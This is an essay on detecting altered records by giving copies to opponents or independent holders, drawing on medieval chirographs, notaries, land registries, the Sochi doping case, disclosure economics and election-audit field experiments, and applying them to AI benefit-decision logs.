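Irwin (2017) studied these records in *The materiality of debt to Jews in England, 1194–1276*, drawing mainly on two collections that hold about 300 of them. Every one made after the 1239 order complied with it. But the cutting was often careless, and by the 1270s scribes commonly shortened the word they cut through. Irwin concludes that the seal had replaced the matching edge as proof that a document was genuine, while the chirograph survived as a way to produce three copies. Very few of the documents predate 1239, so it is uncertain when the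 change began.

The seal made it hard for a lender to invent a debt. If he scraped a figure off his own part, comparing it with the sealed part in the chest would reveal the change. A digital signature guards against both kinds of fraud, because it fails verification if anyone changes a digit.

The Crown kept the chest, but it was not neutral. It taxed Jewish lenders heavily, and Irwin thinks many of the surviving records reached the royal Exchequer as payments of tax, fines or death duties. The king could therefore end up owning debts whose records were kept in his own chest.

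### Working out which copy changed

The same reasoning applies to the disputed benefit claim. In the table, the agency's log shows an income of 1,420 and the claimant says she reported 1,240.

| Copies available | What they show | What a tribunal can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's only | 1,420 | Nothing about whether the figure has changed |
| The agency's and the claimant's, both unsigned | 1,420 and 1,240 | At least one is wrong, but not which |
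| Those two and a third, made at the time and held by an outsider | 1,420, 1,240 and 1,240 | The agency's copy probably changed |
| The agency's, and the claimant's with the agency's signature | 1,420 and a signed 1,240 | The agency acknowledged 1,240 when it signed |
| Three copies made after the system misread the form | 1,420 on all three | Nothing, because no discrepancy is visible |

If the outsider's copy matches the claimant's but not the agency's, the agency's copy was probably altered, though the other two could both have been altered to match. Suppose each keeper has a 5% chance of having altered the figure, independently of the others. The chance that only the agency altered its copy is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 4.5%. The chance that the claimant and the outsider both altered theirs while the agency didn't is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.24%. The odds are therefore 19 to 1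 that the agency altered its copy, and higher still because two people altering a number separately would rarely choose the same one. With only the agency's and the claimant's copies, each would be equally likely to be the altered one.

The calculation fails if the keepers aren't independent. If the outsider is the claimant's brother, or a company whose largest customer is the agency, the tribunal has to judge how likely the outsider and that party are to have acted together, which it can't work out by arithmetic.

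A signature settles the dispute with one fewer copy, if the agency signs when it receives the form. But neither method helps if the agency's software changed 1,240 to 1,420 before anyone made a copy. The claimant would then have to notice the error when her copy arrived, as a landowner could when the court read his agreement aloud.

### The notary's original

In much of continental Europe and Latin America, people who sell a house or settle an inheritance use a notary, a legally trained official who drafts the document, confirms who the parties are, reads it to them and has them sign. (An English or American notary usually does much less.) The notary keeps the original and gives the parties certified copies. If one party alters a copy, the other can ask the notary for a new one, so the forgery achieves very little.

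French notaries normally keep their originals for 75 years and then pass them to public archives. A French court treats what the notary personally did or observed as true unless someone proves forgery in a special procedure. This protection doesn't cover whether the parties' own statements are true. If a buyer and seller declare a price of 200,000 euros before a notary, the document proves that they declared it, but more cash may still have changed hands afterwards.

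Keeping the original with a notary works only if the notary is honest, because the notary can write something false into it. The historian Kathryn Burns found that notaries in colonial Cuzco, in Peru, had clients sign blank pages and filled in the text later. A client who came back for a certified copy would get an accurate copy of whatever the notary had written. A search for alterations would have found nothing, because the signature was genuine and the page had never left the archive.

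Countries with notaries have responded mostly by inspecting them and punishing misconduct. Italian inspectors check each notary's documents every two years. In France, a notary who falsifies a document can go to prison for up to fifteen years. The French profession as a whole also guarantees clients against a notary's misconduct, which gives honest notaries a reason to watch for dishonest ones. These measures make falsification riskier for the notary, but the client still has no second original.

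A notary for AI decisions is possible, but it would need to deal with both parties, as a real notary does. An archive that only receives a nightly file from the benefits agency doesn't do this. If the agency's file contains the figure 1,420, the archive will preserve it even if the claimant's form has a different figure. The archive would also have to receive the form from the claimant, or show her the entry and get her agreement before closing it.

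### When the register decides who owns the land

A land registry can do more than a notary, because its entry may itself decide who owns the land. In England and Wales, once the registry enters someone as the owner, that person holds the legal title even if the transfer behind the entry was a forgery. Buyers can therefore check one register instead of tracing a chain of old deeds, but a mistake in the register has legal effect until it is corrected.

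Some registry mistakes come from believing an applicant. In *Baxter v Mannion* (2011), a man applied for ownership of a field, claiming he had occupied it for the required ten years. The registry wrote to the owner, who didn't answer in time, and registered the applicant. The owner later proved that the man had not occupied the field for ten years, and the Court of Appeal let the owner have it back.

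Other register errors start with forgery. In *Swift 1st v Chief Land Registrar* (2015), fraudsters forged a homeowner's signature on a mortgage and the registry recorded it. The homeowner got the mortgage removed, and the court held that the registry had to compensate the lender, which had relied on the register. Correcting the error therefore required the power to change the entry and public money to compensate the innocent party who lost out.

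Landholders used to keep their own documents, which could be checked against the official record. Copyholders, who held land from a manor, had a copy of their entry in the manor court's roll. The *Forgery Act 1861* made fraudulently forging either the roll or the copy punishable by penal servitude for life. Until 2003 the English land registry gave owners a certificate and normally required it before recording a sale, so a thief needed the certificate as well as a forged signature.

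That safeguard depended on who had the certificate. In *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), a case from the colony of Victoria, a landowner had left her certificate with her solicitor. He forged a transfer to a man who didn't exist, registered it, and borrowed money on the land in that man's name. The Privy Council gave her the land back, and the lenders bore the loss. England has since abolished its certificates. Owners there can sign up for email alerts about activity on their property, but the alerts don't block a sale.

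Officials can also corrupt a register from inside. A Kenyan government inquiry estimated in 2004 that officials had helped to create some 200,000 illegal titles, mostly to public land. Kenya's 2010 constitution withdrew protection from unlawfully acquired property. In *Dina Management v County Government of Mombasa* (2023), the Supreme Court examined the original grant behind a company's registered title, found the grant irregular, and refused to protect the company even though it had bought the land from someone else. This makes fraud less rewarding, but buyers can no longer rely on the register alone, as it was meant to let them do.

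### Dividing a sample of food

British food inspectors apply the idea of the three-part deed to physical samples. Under the Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875, an inspector who bought milk for testing had to offer to divide it on the spot into three sealed parts, so that the seller, the analyst and the inspector each had one. Under similar modern rules in England, the officer gives one part to the trader, sends another to the authority's analyst, and keeps the third. If the trader disputes the result, the third part can go to the Government Chemist, whose laboratory acts as referee.

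The trader doesn't have to accept the authority's word, because they can have their part of the sample tested by a laboratory they choose. But the authority keeps the referee's part until there is a dispute, so the arrangement also relies on the seal.

Dividing a physical sample, unlike copying a document, can produce parts that differ. Aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces on nuts and dried fruit, can be concentrated in a handful of items in a large sack. If an officer divided the sack among three jars without mixing it, two honest laboratories could reach opposite results. The sampling rules therefore require blending the material before dividing it. Blending doesn't solve the problem for bacteria, which are unevenly spread and can multiply or die in storage, so officers don't normally divide samples meant for bacterial tests.

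### Two bottles in one laboratory

Anti-doping officers also divide a sample, but the athlete keeps none of it. The athlete pours urine into two bottles, A and B, and seals them. Both normally go to the same laboratory, which tests A and stores B. If A is positive, the athlete can ask for a test of B and attend when the laboratory opens it. The second test catches a mix-up or a faulty test of A, but gives much less protection against the laboratory, which holds both bottles.

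At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, people working for the Russian state used that weakness to help the athletes. According to the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, and a later investigation by the lawyer Richard McLaren, staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the laboratory wall. Security officers had found a way to open the caps, which the manufacturer had designed to break if removed. They replaced the urine in both bottles with clean urine that the athletes had supplied months earlier, so the A and B samples agreed even though both were false.

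Investigators found the fraud through signs the swappers had overlooked. The caps were scratched on the inside, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, because someone had added it to make the clean urine resemble the original. Even so, the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 athletes in 2018, finding too little evidence that each of them had taken part. If an independent body in another country had kept a sealed bottle from each athlete, the court would have had something to compare with the athlete's sample.

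### What carries over to digital records

A scribe made every part of a chirograph before anyone knew there would be a dispute, so neither side could tailor its copy to the argument. The parties sometimes collected their copies later, though. Phillips describes fines with two dates, one set for collecting the copies and one on which the parties actually did so. The gap was usually a few months at most but occasionally several years. Software can remove this delay, since the agency's web form could return a copy within a second of receiving the claim, before the system has decided it.

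Files are also easier to match than physical samples such as jars of ground figs, because two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes. But each copy needs enough detail to identify it. The parties' pieces of a fine usually omitted the county, which the scribe wrote on the foot, and archivists have had to file stray pieces under "Unknown Counties". A claimant's copy without a claim number would be just as hard to place.

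Copies can also stop matching for honest reasons. Until 1360, clerks wrote outsiders' challenges on the back of the foot, the court's piece, so it gained notes that the other pieces lacked. The agency's file will similarly gain appeals and corrections after March, so an auditor should compare only what existed when the agency handed over the claimant's copy.

Officials in nineteenth-century Paris kept two sets of the city's registers of births, marriages and deaths, one in a city building and the other at the law courts. Fires during the fighting of May 1871 destroyed both. Officials rebuilt about a third of the entries, partly from notaries' files and papers that families kept at home. Keeping digital copies apart takes more effort than keeping paper ones apart.

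A claimant's online account gives her even less separation than those two buildings. The agency's server builds the page from the agency's database each time she opens it, so if the entry changes, what she sees changes too, as happened with the overwritten Universal Credit statements. She has a counterpart copy only once the file is on her own device or with an adviser, where the agency can't access it.

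## Why it matters that the holders are opponents

The reason to give copies to an opponent is that an opponent has a motive to check them. A claimant who loses her benefit if a wrong figure stands has a reason to read the decision record. A cloud storage company could keep her copy out of the agency's reach just as well as an advice charity could, but it has no reason to open the file.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

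1. Every material item in the record, meaning one that could change the decision, helps at least one holder.
2. That holder has the item, sees its worth and can afford to produce it.
3. No holder can forge an item.
4. A forum, such as a tribunal, hears all sides and can act on what it learns.

Therefore no material item stays hidden.

In the benefit case, a signed receipt for 1,240 helps the claimant, so she shows it to the tribunal. If she typed 1,420, the agency shows its copy instead. Neither side has to care about the truth, as long as each produces the records that help it. But this works only for records that somebody holds. If nobody recorded a caseworker's phone call, neither side can produce a record of it.

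### How silence gives a party away

Part of the argument works even when only one party has the information. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxed apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, while buyers know only that it holds between zero and 100. He may be vague but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later at no cost. If he promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have promised seven and charged more. If he promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

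Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal them but not misreport them. He assumes that reporting costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. The second assumption is strong, because it means the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Zhao proves that the keeper of a log cannot establish such a statement from the log alone.

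An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters that the holders are opponents. An agency's AI system refuses 100 claims, and 0, 10, 20 or 30 of the refusals are wrong, with equal probability. The agency's log shows how many are wrong. An ombudsman orders the agency to pay 1,000 pounds for each wrong refusal. If nobody produces a record, the ombudsman uses the best available estimate of the number of wrong refusals.

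If the ombudsman expected every agency to withhold its log, it would bill each one for the average, 15 wrong refusals. An agency with 0 or 10 would then save money by producing its log. Once those agencies do so, the agencies still withholding theirs must have 20 or 30, and the average rises to 25. An agency with 20 then saves money by producing its log too. Only agencies with 30 are left, and the ombudsman bills them for 30, so they gain nothing by withholding their logs.

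Now suppose that half of all agencies have lost the log by accident, and the ombudsman cannot tell which. Agencies with 0 or 10 wrong refusals still produce their logs if they have them, but those with 20 or 30 withhold them and claim they were lost in a crash. The agencies that produce no log are then those that lost it (half of all agencies, averaging 15 wrong refusals) and those hiding it (a quarter of all agencies, averaging 25). The ombudsman's best estimate for an agency with no log is (0.5 × 15 + 0.25 × 25) / 0.75, or about 18.3 wrong refusals. An agency hiding 30 wrong refusals therefore pays about 18,300 pounds instead of 30,000, and an agency that made no errors but lost its log also pays about 18,300.

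### What an opponent adds

Suppose a claimants' union also holds copies of the 100 records, and it too has lost them in half of all cases, independently of the agency. The union wants a high bill, so it produces its copies when they show 20 or 30 wrong refusals and withholds them when they show 0 or 10. If neither side produces anything, the best estimate is 15. The table also includes a neutral archive, which loses its copies equally often but produces whatever it has.

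| Who holds the records | Chance that the number comes out if it is 0 or 10 | Chance that it comes out if it is 20 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency only | 50% | 0% |
| The agency and the union | 50% | 50% |
| The agency and the archive | 75% | 50% |

The union makes a large difference in the bad cases, which never come out when the agency alone has the records. But the archive does equally well there, and better in the other cases, because it does not sit on news that favours the agency. (If the ombudsman knew that the union still had its copies, the union's silence would give it away, as the apple seller's does, and the number would always come out.)

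So an opponent's willingness to speak up is not enough to make it a better holder than an honest neutral party. But the example favors the archive by assuming that its copies are as accurate as the union's and that it will search them for wrong refusals. A real archive might have only what the agency sent, and somebody would have to pay it to search.

It matters more that opponents hold the copies when the forum draws no conclusions from silence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises Milgrom and Roberts's 1986 study of this problem, in which the parties can conceal information but not falsify it. A sophisticated decision maker understands the parties' motives and allows for what they may be hiding. An unsophisticated one learns only what somebody shows, and is more likely to get the information when several parties with conflicting interests have it.

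The courts that convicted sub-postmasters were closer to the unsophisticated kind. Grossman's buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, but these courts presumed that Horizon was working, so a sub-postmaster needed a record of her own.

### How little a holder may need to prove

Claimants lose papers, but partial proof can still be enough. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied several informed parties who speak in turn to an uninformed decision maker and can prove only some of what they say. The decision maker needs surprisingly little proof to work out the whole truth, even without knowing anything about the parties' preferences except that they conflict.

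For example, suppose a claimant reported an income of 1,240, but only a strip of the signed paper receipt survives, showing the last two digits, 40. The strip cannot prove that the claimant reported 1,240, but it rules out an altered figure of 1,420. If the tribunal accepts the agency's figure unless the claimant can disprove it, the agency gains nothing by submitting 1,420. A hash of the original entry could rule out the altered figure in the same way.

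The parties in these models know the facts. A claimant knows what she typed but not the score at which the system refuses people, so if the agency misstates that score, she cannot tell that there is anything to disprove.

### Who will go and look

Someone also has to search for evidence that nobody has yet, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire opponents to do it. As Beniers and colleagues describe the theory, a decision maker wants to know the arguments for and against a change. What an investigator found is hard to verify, so the decision maker can base the investigator's pay only on the resulting decision.

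A single investigator is badly suited to searching for evidence on both sides. If they find evidence for a change and then evidence against it, they end up where they would have been after finding nothing, so they would do better to stop after the first discovery. With a separate investigator for each side, both have a reason to search.

This can be expensive. Suppose a search in the version by Beniers and colleagues costs 100 pounds and succeeds half the time. An advocate changes the decision only if their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens one time in four. The advocate therefore needs 400 pounds per win to cover the cost of searching.

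The theory counts against a neutral investigator only if the investigator's pay depends on the decision. A salaried inspector earns the same whatever the outcome, so they have no reason to stop halfway, but also no financial reason to search hard.

### Records that a holder can invent

Grossman and Milgrom assume that lying is impossible. Digital signatures make that assumption realistic for receipts, but the agency can still record false settings and sign them. The claimant would then hold a genuine copy of a false statement, which she could use only if something else contradicted it.

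Forgery can also be possible but require a lot of money or labor. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) gives the example of a manager who has staff fabricate data and so has fewer of them left for productive work. These demands discourage forgery, but they discourage a large agency less than they discourage a claimant.

### When the holders make a deal

Opponents can agree to keep something hidden. Suppose the mistaken income limit of 1,200 in the earlier example cost 400 people 1,500 pounds each, and only one of them has noticed. Her record is worth 1,500 pounds to her but could cost the agency 600,000. If the agency pays her 5,000 to settle and say nothing, both of them gain at the expense of the other 399 people.

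In *Information agreements*, Aköz and Samsonov work out when parties can benefit from agreeing to limit what a decision maker learns. If all the information would come out without an agreement, the parties cannot all benefit when some weighted sum of their payoffs is the same whatever the decision. A dispute over one award meets this condition, because each pound the claimant gains is a pound the agency loses. The condition no longer holds once the same record could lead to 399 more claims.

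Their main example has a Left, a Right and a Centrist party competing for one voter. The Centrist party is best for her with probability 0.8, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Left and Right each score 3 for winning, 1 if the Centrist party wins and 0 if the other extreme wins. If the voter learns which party is best, Left and Right each expect to score 1.1. Although each would rather see the Centrist party win than the other, they can both raise their expected score to 1.2 by jointly promoting a biased expert. When Left or Right is best, the expert endorses that party. When the Centrist party is best, the expert endorses Left one time in eight, Right one time in eight, and the Centrist party otherwise. The voter still does best to follow the expert's advice, but it leads her to the right party only 80% of the time, the same as if she had voted Centrist without any advice.

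*Efficient Communication in Organizations* shows that, in its model, consulting parties with opposed interests in public, one after another, is the only procedure that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. That helps once a case reaches a forum, but the agency's payment of 5,000 pounds would keep it from getting there. Having more holders protects better against settlements, because the agency would have to buy off everyone who noticed. A union that held all 400 records would also have more to lose by keeping quiet about them.

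### People who hold no copy

A record can contain information that helps none of the parties who hold it. Suppose an employer's AI system chooses staff for redundancy and marks down part-time workers. A full-time employee challenges her dismissal, and her copy of the record shows the markdown. Raising it wouldn't help her case, because the markdown improved her own ranking, and the employer would rather not discuss it. Only the part-time workers would benefit from its disclosure, and none of them is a party to the dispute.

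A representative, such as a union or a regulator, could hold a copy for a group that has none, but someone must foresee which groups will need one. Items that help both parties pose no problem, as when both sides in a lawsuit quote the same chat transcript.

### Items whose value nobody sees

A patient in the Bern intensive care unit who had a copy of her own risk scores would have had no reason to think that the time of her last laboratory test mattered, because the alarm model's fault was visible only in data from many patients.

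Holders can guard against this by automatically keeping the whole record, including the parts that look useless, but that gives a tribunal more to read. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of items, the salesman may show the most favourable ones. If a record has 40 entries and the tribunal has time for three from each side, it will see six that the parties picked to help their own cases. Milgrom's buyer knows what the salesman is doing and assumes the rest are less favourable, but a tribunal that reasons the same way still won't know what the unread entries contain.

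### Unequal money and skill

A claimant may have the decisive item but be unable to use it. Suppose an expert would charge 3,000 pounds to examine her decision record, and her claim is worth 1,500 pounds. Even if she were certain to win, she would lose money by hiring the expert, unless the tribunal made the agency pay the fee. The agency has 600,000 pounds at stake and can easily afford an expert.

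The weaker side may also give up early. Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence first, the other may stop because the best it can still get is a draw. To keep both searching, the decision maker has to pay them something for a draw as well. An adviser whom the claimant pays only for a win earns nothing for a draw, and if the agency has produced strong evidence, matching it would still leave the claim refused.

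Both problems are smaller when it costs little to prove what happened. Free software can quickly check the signature on a receipt, so a dispute about what the claimant typed needs no expert. For harder questions, a union could hire one expert for all 400 people at a cost of 7.50 pounds each. Unrepresented claimants with unusual cases would still be at a disadvantage.

### Why two copies are not two checks

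Giving copies to more people helps less than it seems to if the same fault can mislead all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from reliability engineering, where it describes backup parts that fail for a shared reason:

escape probability = g + (1 − g)qᵏ

Here k is the number of reviewers, g is the probability that a common cause makes all of them miss a fault, and q is the probability that each reviewer independently misses it when there is no common cause. The fault goes undetected if the common cause occurs, or if it doesn't and all k reviewers miss it anyway.

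Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. Applying it to people who hold records is an analogy, and the values here are invented. A common cause might be a web form that changes 1,240 to 1,420 before anyone gets a copy. If 30% of faults are like that, g is 0.3. If, in the remaining cases, there is a 40% chance that a holder has lost her copy or failed to read it, q is 0.4.

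| Number of holders | Faults that escape when g is 0.3 | Faults that escape when g is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 41.2% | 16% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 0.01% |

With a common cause, adding a second holder reduces the share of faults that escape from 58% to 41.2%, and adding more holders cannot reduce it below 30%. With two fully independent holders, 16% escape. Part of that gap arises because each independent holder misses fewer faults to begin with. If two independent holders each missed 58%, 33.6% would escape, which is still less than 41.2%.

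Measuring g is hard in practice. In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, each reviewer misses 10% of faults and two reviewers together miss 4.94%. Those figures fit equally well whether all reviewers share a blind spot or faults simply vary in difficulty, but nine reviewers would miss 4.64% in the first case and 0.94% in the second. Only tests with three or more reviewers can distinguish these explanations.

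Making the second holder an opponent lowers q, because she has a reason to keep her copy and read it. It doesn't change g if she gets her copy from the agency's server after the fault. To lower g, she needs a record she made herself, such as a note of the figure she typed.

The tools used to read the records can also be a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander model an outside firm that audits an AI system with AI models from the same family as the system's own, and an in-house team that uses unrelated tools. For the type of fault that each is worst at catching, the outside firm finds and reports 8.9% of the faults the system missed, and the in-house team finds and reports 51.6%. These percentages depend on values they assumed, but the warning applies to any adviser who uses the agency's own AI model to check the agency's log.

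### An opponent or a neutral auditor

A claimant looks for errors that cost her money. She knows what she typed, so she can spot a wrong figure that would look normal to anyone else. An auditor who draws 200 claims at random from 10,000 has a 2% chance of picking hers, and would probably see nothing odd about 1,420. But the auditor can compare claims, while the claimant sees only her own, so the auditor might notice that the system refused everyone whose figure was between 1,200 and 1,300 in the same week.

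An auditor may also find an error and not report it, particularly if the agency pays the fee. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm reports 90% of the errors it finds when the audited organisation pays it, and 100% when a third party appoints and pays it. These figures are assumptions, but field experiments with auditors have tested how much it matters who pays. A claimant who finds an error that cost her money has a strong reason to report it.

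An applicant has no reason to report an error in her favour. If the system approves people whose incomes are above the limit, they will not complain, even if they have kept their receipts. The agency could recover the money, but it would have to notice the fault and admit it. An auditor who samples approvals as well as refusals might find it.

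## Evidence from elections and inspections

The best field evidence on whether outside copies change behaviour comes from elections and factory inspections, not from AI. Like the benefits agency, an election official produces a record that determines an important outcome, and may have a chance to change it before anyone else relies on it.

### Photographing the count in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010, staff counted the votes at each polling centre and wrote the totals on results forms. They posted one copy of each form on the outside wall and sent another in a sealed bag to a provincial office, which forwarded the results to Kabul. The ballots stayed in local storage. Over the next month, a candidate's friends in the provincial office could change the result just by changing the copy sent there.

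Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, compared the totals posted on the walls of polling centres with those the election commission later published online. The totals differed at 78% of the 346 polling stations for which they had both (a centre usually contains several stations). In one case, the form on the wall recorded votes for several candidates, but the form in Kabul, which should have been a carbon copy, recorded no votes and had a different manager's name.

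The researchers also ran an experiment at 471 centres in 19 provincial capitals. On election day their staff gave the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres a letter announcing that researchers would photograph the results forms the next day and compare them with the official figures. Staff then tried to photograph the forms at all 471 centres, so the experiment measures the effect of telling officials about a copy, not the effect of making one.

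| Outcome | No letter | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Centres where candidates' agents reportedly stole or damaged results forms | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| Votes per station for the best-connected candidate | About 21 | About 15 |
| Results forms that the researchers managed to photograph | 15% | 20% |

The drop in theft is very unlikely to be chance, though the figures come from what people living nearby told the researchers. The drop in votes is less certain, because a difference that large would turn up about one time in twelve even if the letters had no effect. It concerns the candidate in each province with the most ties to President Karzai, the government and election officials. The letters had no detectable effect on candidates without known connections.

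The photographs should have given the most direct test, but the researchers got so few that the comparison is difficult. For candidates with ties to the provincial office, the vote count changed by an average of 17.2 votes between the posted form and the website at centres without a letter, and by 5.5 votes at centres with one. However, the letter may have persuaded honest managers in particular to post their forms, which would make the warned centres appear to have less fraud than they did. To allow for the extra forms, Callen and Long dropped the 30% of readings from warned centres with the smallest changes and then, separately, the 30% with the largest. The letter reduced the average change by 9.4 votes in the first calculation and 17.2 in the second. The margin of error around that range includes zero.

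Managers may also have passed the warning on. The best-connected candidate got about seven fewer votes at centres that had a warned centre within a kilometre. That estimate is imprecise too, but if it is right, the letters also reduced fraud at centres that didn't get one, and the main comparison understates their effect. However, a *Slate* article quoted in *The American Prospect* says that determined candidates turned to other ways of cheating. The researchers worked only in secure areas of provincial capitals, so the results may not hold in the countryside, where most polling centres were.

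Covering 471 centres cost just over $100,000, while the largest foreign observer mission spent about $10 million and reached about 85 centres.

Neutral researchers held the copies in this experiment. Candidates' agents could legally watch the voting and were present at most centres in their candidate's area, but residents reported that agents had stolen or damaged election materials at 62 of the 471 centres. Opponents who keep evidence because it helps them may also destroy evidence that doesn't, and a form posted where anyone can photograph it is also easy to tear down.

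### Three letters in Uganda

Callen, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, tested a similar warning at 1,001 polling centres in Uganda's presidential election of February 2011. They sent no letter to 320 centres and delivered one of three letters to the rest, with 227 centres receiving each version. The first letter announced that researchers would photograph the posted tally and compare it with the official result. The second reminded managers that misreporting the vote could bring a fine of about 1,000 dollars, five years in prison, or both. The third combined the two messages.

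Ugandan law requires managers to post the tally, but the researchers found none at 77.5% of the sampled sites. Receiving any letter reduced the share of missing tallies by 5.6 percentage points across the whole sample and by 10.8 points outside the north. In the north, the researchers had sampled only areas affected by war.

The team also looked at the last two digits of the winner's official total. People who invent numbers tend to pick neighbouring digits, as in 34 or 21, which end about 18% of honest counts. These endings were more common than that in the sample, and the letters reduced their frequency by 7.9 percentage points.

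The letter about punishment worked roughly as well as the one about photographs, and combining them did no better. Perhaps any letter from accredited observers made managers feel watched. The Ugandan results therefore suggest that outside attention helps in general, but they can't show that the copy itself mattered.

The researchers found little evidence that the letters changed how many votes the incumbent, Yoweri Museveni, received. When they excluded the centres with his highest and lowest totals, the letter about photographs lowered his vote by about 3%, but the evidence for this effect is weak. At the centres where they got a photograph, the letters lowered Museveni's total on the wall by more than they lowered his official total. Officials higher up may have added votes back, although Callen and colleagues had no other evidence of this and the photographed centres were not a representative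 sample. If so, the letters moved some of the fraud from the polling centre to a later stage, where only a comparison with the photographs could find it.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela, the opposing parties themselves hold copies of the record, as they would under the counterpart-copy proposal. Each of the country's 30,000 voting machines prints a tally sheet, or *acta*, according to Newsday. The sheet gives each candidate's total at its polling station. The Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted in Venezuela* explains that party witnesses have a legal right to an official copy. The Center, an American organisation that observes elections, watched seven stations close on 28 July 2024. At all seven, the witnesses were able to sign the sheet and take a copy.

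Shortly after midnight, with 80% of the votes counted, the electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2%, against 44.2% for the opposition's Edmundo González Urrutia. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) reports that the council published no results for individual polling stations, blamed a cyberattack without offering evidence of one, and cancelled three audits that could have tested the claim. It also reports that the opposition had meanwhile collected tally sheets from 81.7% of stations and was posting them online. Those sheets gave González about 67% of the vote.

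Leaving out sheets that favoured Maduro could not have produced this result, although the opposition had an obvious motive to do so. If González won 67% at the stations with published sheets and no votes anywhere else, he would still have 0.67 × 0.817, or about 55% of the national vote, provided the other stations were of similar size. Turnout was 60% on the collected sheets and 59% in the council's national figure, which gives no sign that the missing stations were unusual.

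Forgery was the more serious possibility, and several checks addressed it. Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, told Chamorro in the interview *The records confirm that Edmundo Gonzalez obtained 70% of the votes* that it had reviewed 24,533 sheets. CBS News reported that one of the Center's experts vouched for the sheets before the Organization of American States that October. Curaçao Chronicle's *UN and Carter Center condemn lack of transparency* reported that a United Nations panel examined a small sample and found all the security features in place. The council also had a paper copy from every station and could have exposed a forged sheet by publishing the real one, but it published none.

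Collecting the sheets was not always as easy as at those seven stations. Curaçao Chronicle also mentions reports that officials often prevented opposition witnesses from getting their copies. A right to a copy is worth less when the other side's staff control the printer and who can enter the station.

Before the vote, the council's own system looked close to the best form of single-custodian logging. The council had let the parties watch a thorough series of audits, the machines printed a paper receipt for each voter, and The Carter Center found that parties and civil society groups rightly trusted the system to count accurately. These safeguards did not help once the council withheld the station results. The witnesses' copies allowed outsiders to say that the official result was apparently false, rather than only that nobody could verify it.

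But the argument for giving copies to opponents also depends on having an institution that can act on the evidence, and Venezuela had none. The government controlled both the courts and the electoral council. The Supreme Tribunal upheld the official result in August 2024, and Maduro began a third term the following January.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an annual audit. Auditors visit three times, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and send a report to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of another arrangement with 473 plants, about half of them chosen at random to use it.

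The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying their auditors about 24,000 on average. That was apparently less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably took none. Under the new system, engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the colleges'.

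The ordinary audits were mostly false. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The table uses the researchers' estimates for all pollutants together. The last row is the second row divided by the first.

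| | Plant picks and pays the auditor | Random auditor, central pay, repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, by the repeat readings | 44% | 38% |
| Readings over the limit, by the auditors' reports | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that reached the regulator | About 35% | About 86% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed a 90% reporting rate for auditors paid by the audited organisation. Gujarat's ordinary auditors did far worse, but the comparison is loose because an auditor who never measures anything finds no errors to report.

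Several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so better auditors didn't explain the change. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, nearly all of it at the dirtiest plants. This is probably because the regulator ordered or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

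Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of central payment, random assignment and repeat readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

The Gujarat experiment tests the independence of the checker, not the possession of copies, since no plant, neighbour or rival kept a copy of anyone's record. A repeat reading measures the same drain again, so it can expose a false report in a way that a duplicate of the report could not.

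### From vote counts to AI decisions

A polling station's result is a short, public list of numbers that anyone can photograph and compare with the official figure. Each results sheet covers hundreds of voters, so 24,533 sheets were enough to check a national election. By contrast, an AI decision about a benefit claim is private and concerns one household. To check 10,000 refusals in the same way, a claimants' union would need 10,000 copies and the consent of the people described in them.

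The claimants also have no organization like a political party to support them. Venezuela's opposition knew months ahead which evening it would need the tally sheets, and it placed witnesses at thousands of polling stations to collect them. People apply for benefits individually, and most don't expect a dispute.

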